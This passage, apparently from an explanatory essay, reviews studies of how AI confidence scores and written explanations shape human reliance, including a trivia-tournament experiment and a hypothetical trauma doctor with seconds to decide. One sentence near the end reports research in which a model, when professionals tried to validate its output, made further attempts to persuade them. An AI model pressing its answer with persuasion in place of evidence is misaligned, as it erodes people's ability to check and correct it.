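A few words can express doubt more quickly than a diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Both phrases take at most a second or two to read.

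### Clues and quotations in a live trivia contest

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied written reasons in two trivia tournaments, where wrong answers hurt a team's score. Twenty-three experienced players formed teams, and each team had two AI systems chosen from a pool of 16. On the questions that tested advice, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer.

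In one question, the team had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It answered nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A team that followed the more confident AI would have been wrong, but it could check the answer in seconds using the atomic numbers. Boron is 5 and fluorine is 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.

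When people and the AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's confidence also did little better than chance. The bare probability that looked promising in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is therefore useful only if a system's confidence tracks its accuracy on the cases where people need help.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players trusted an explanation more if it contained quotations or looked similar to the question, and neither feature predicted whether the AI was right. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that it was. A quoted clue can direct someone to the decisive fact, but it can also make a bad answer look well researched.

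When teams had advice from two AI systems and one agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were particularly prone to this. Overall, underreliance was more common than overreliance, at 3.9% of opportunities against 1.7%. Skilled people who commit to an answer first may need reasons that help them give it up more than they need protection from persuasive prose.

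With practice, the share of wrong answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The players saw their AI teammates succeed and fail on earlier questions, and they learned each time whether an answer was right. Most of the screeners at MIT Solve and the people in one-off online experiments had no comparable chance to learn when fluent advice was unreliable.

### Which written reasons a hurried person can check

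A language model can produce any of these formats for the child who may need a transfusion, and they demand very different amounts of work from the doctor:

| Format | Example | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the decisive fact | "Systolic pressure has fallen from 96 to 78" | Look at the monitor |
| Doubt marked on one fact | "Abdominal tenderness: recorded once, not confirmed" | Examine the abdomen again |
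| Source | A link to a transfusion guideline | Recall the guideline, or open it and find the passage |
| Paragraph of reasons | Six sentences on why the injuries suggest bleeding | Read it all and work out which claim matters |
| Full reasoning | Eight linked steps, each with a percentage | Judge every step and how it affects the others |

The pointer is quickest because it identifies where she should look and what she should find there. The clues in the trivia contest and the one-line reasons in the first convoy experiment worked the same way. The pointer's weakness is that it covers only one fact. If a badly fitted cuff is making the blood pressure reading fall, the monitor will match the AI's reason, but the recommendation may still be wrong.

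A language model can save time by marking which uncertain fact the decision-maker should recheck. A confidence percentage for the whole answer takes no longer to read, but the decision-maker still has to find the doubtful fact. With only a minute to decide, a cited source is useful only to someone who already knows what it contains. Having to open a link makes checking slower, though the link may help people who review the case later.

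Asking the model to defend its answer could take the longest. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes research in which, when professionals tried to validate a model's output, the model made further attempts to persuade them. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" may get another fluent paragraph to read but no new evidence about the child.

How many seconds written reasons add to a decision is largely unknown, because the main results of these experiments do not include reading times. The closest measurement is still the fourfold increase in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 100-word paragraph takes 25 seconds to read. Clinicians in the trauma simulation had 30 seconds left after the spoken report, so reading such a paragraph would use most of that time before they had checked any of its claims.

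Only one of these studies appears to have varied how much time people had. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes University of Pennsylvania work on how time pressure and incentives affect people's willingness to let an AI think for them. That work concerns deference to AI in general, not the effect of adding written reasons to a recommendation. The closest test of written reasons under a deadline is therefore still Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, in which a 30-second limit cancelled the benefit of ChatGPT's explanations. Those explanations were ordinary paragraphs, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single line that directs the reader to one checkable fact.
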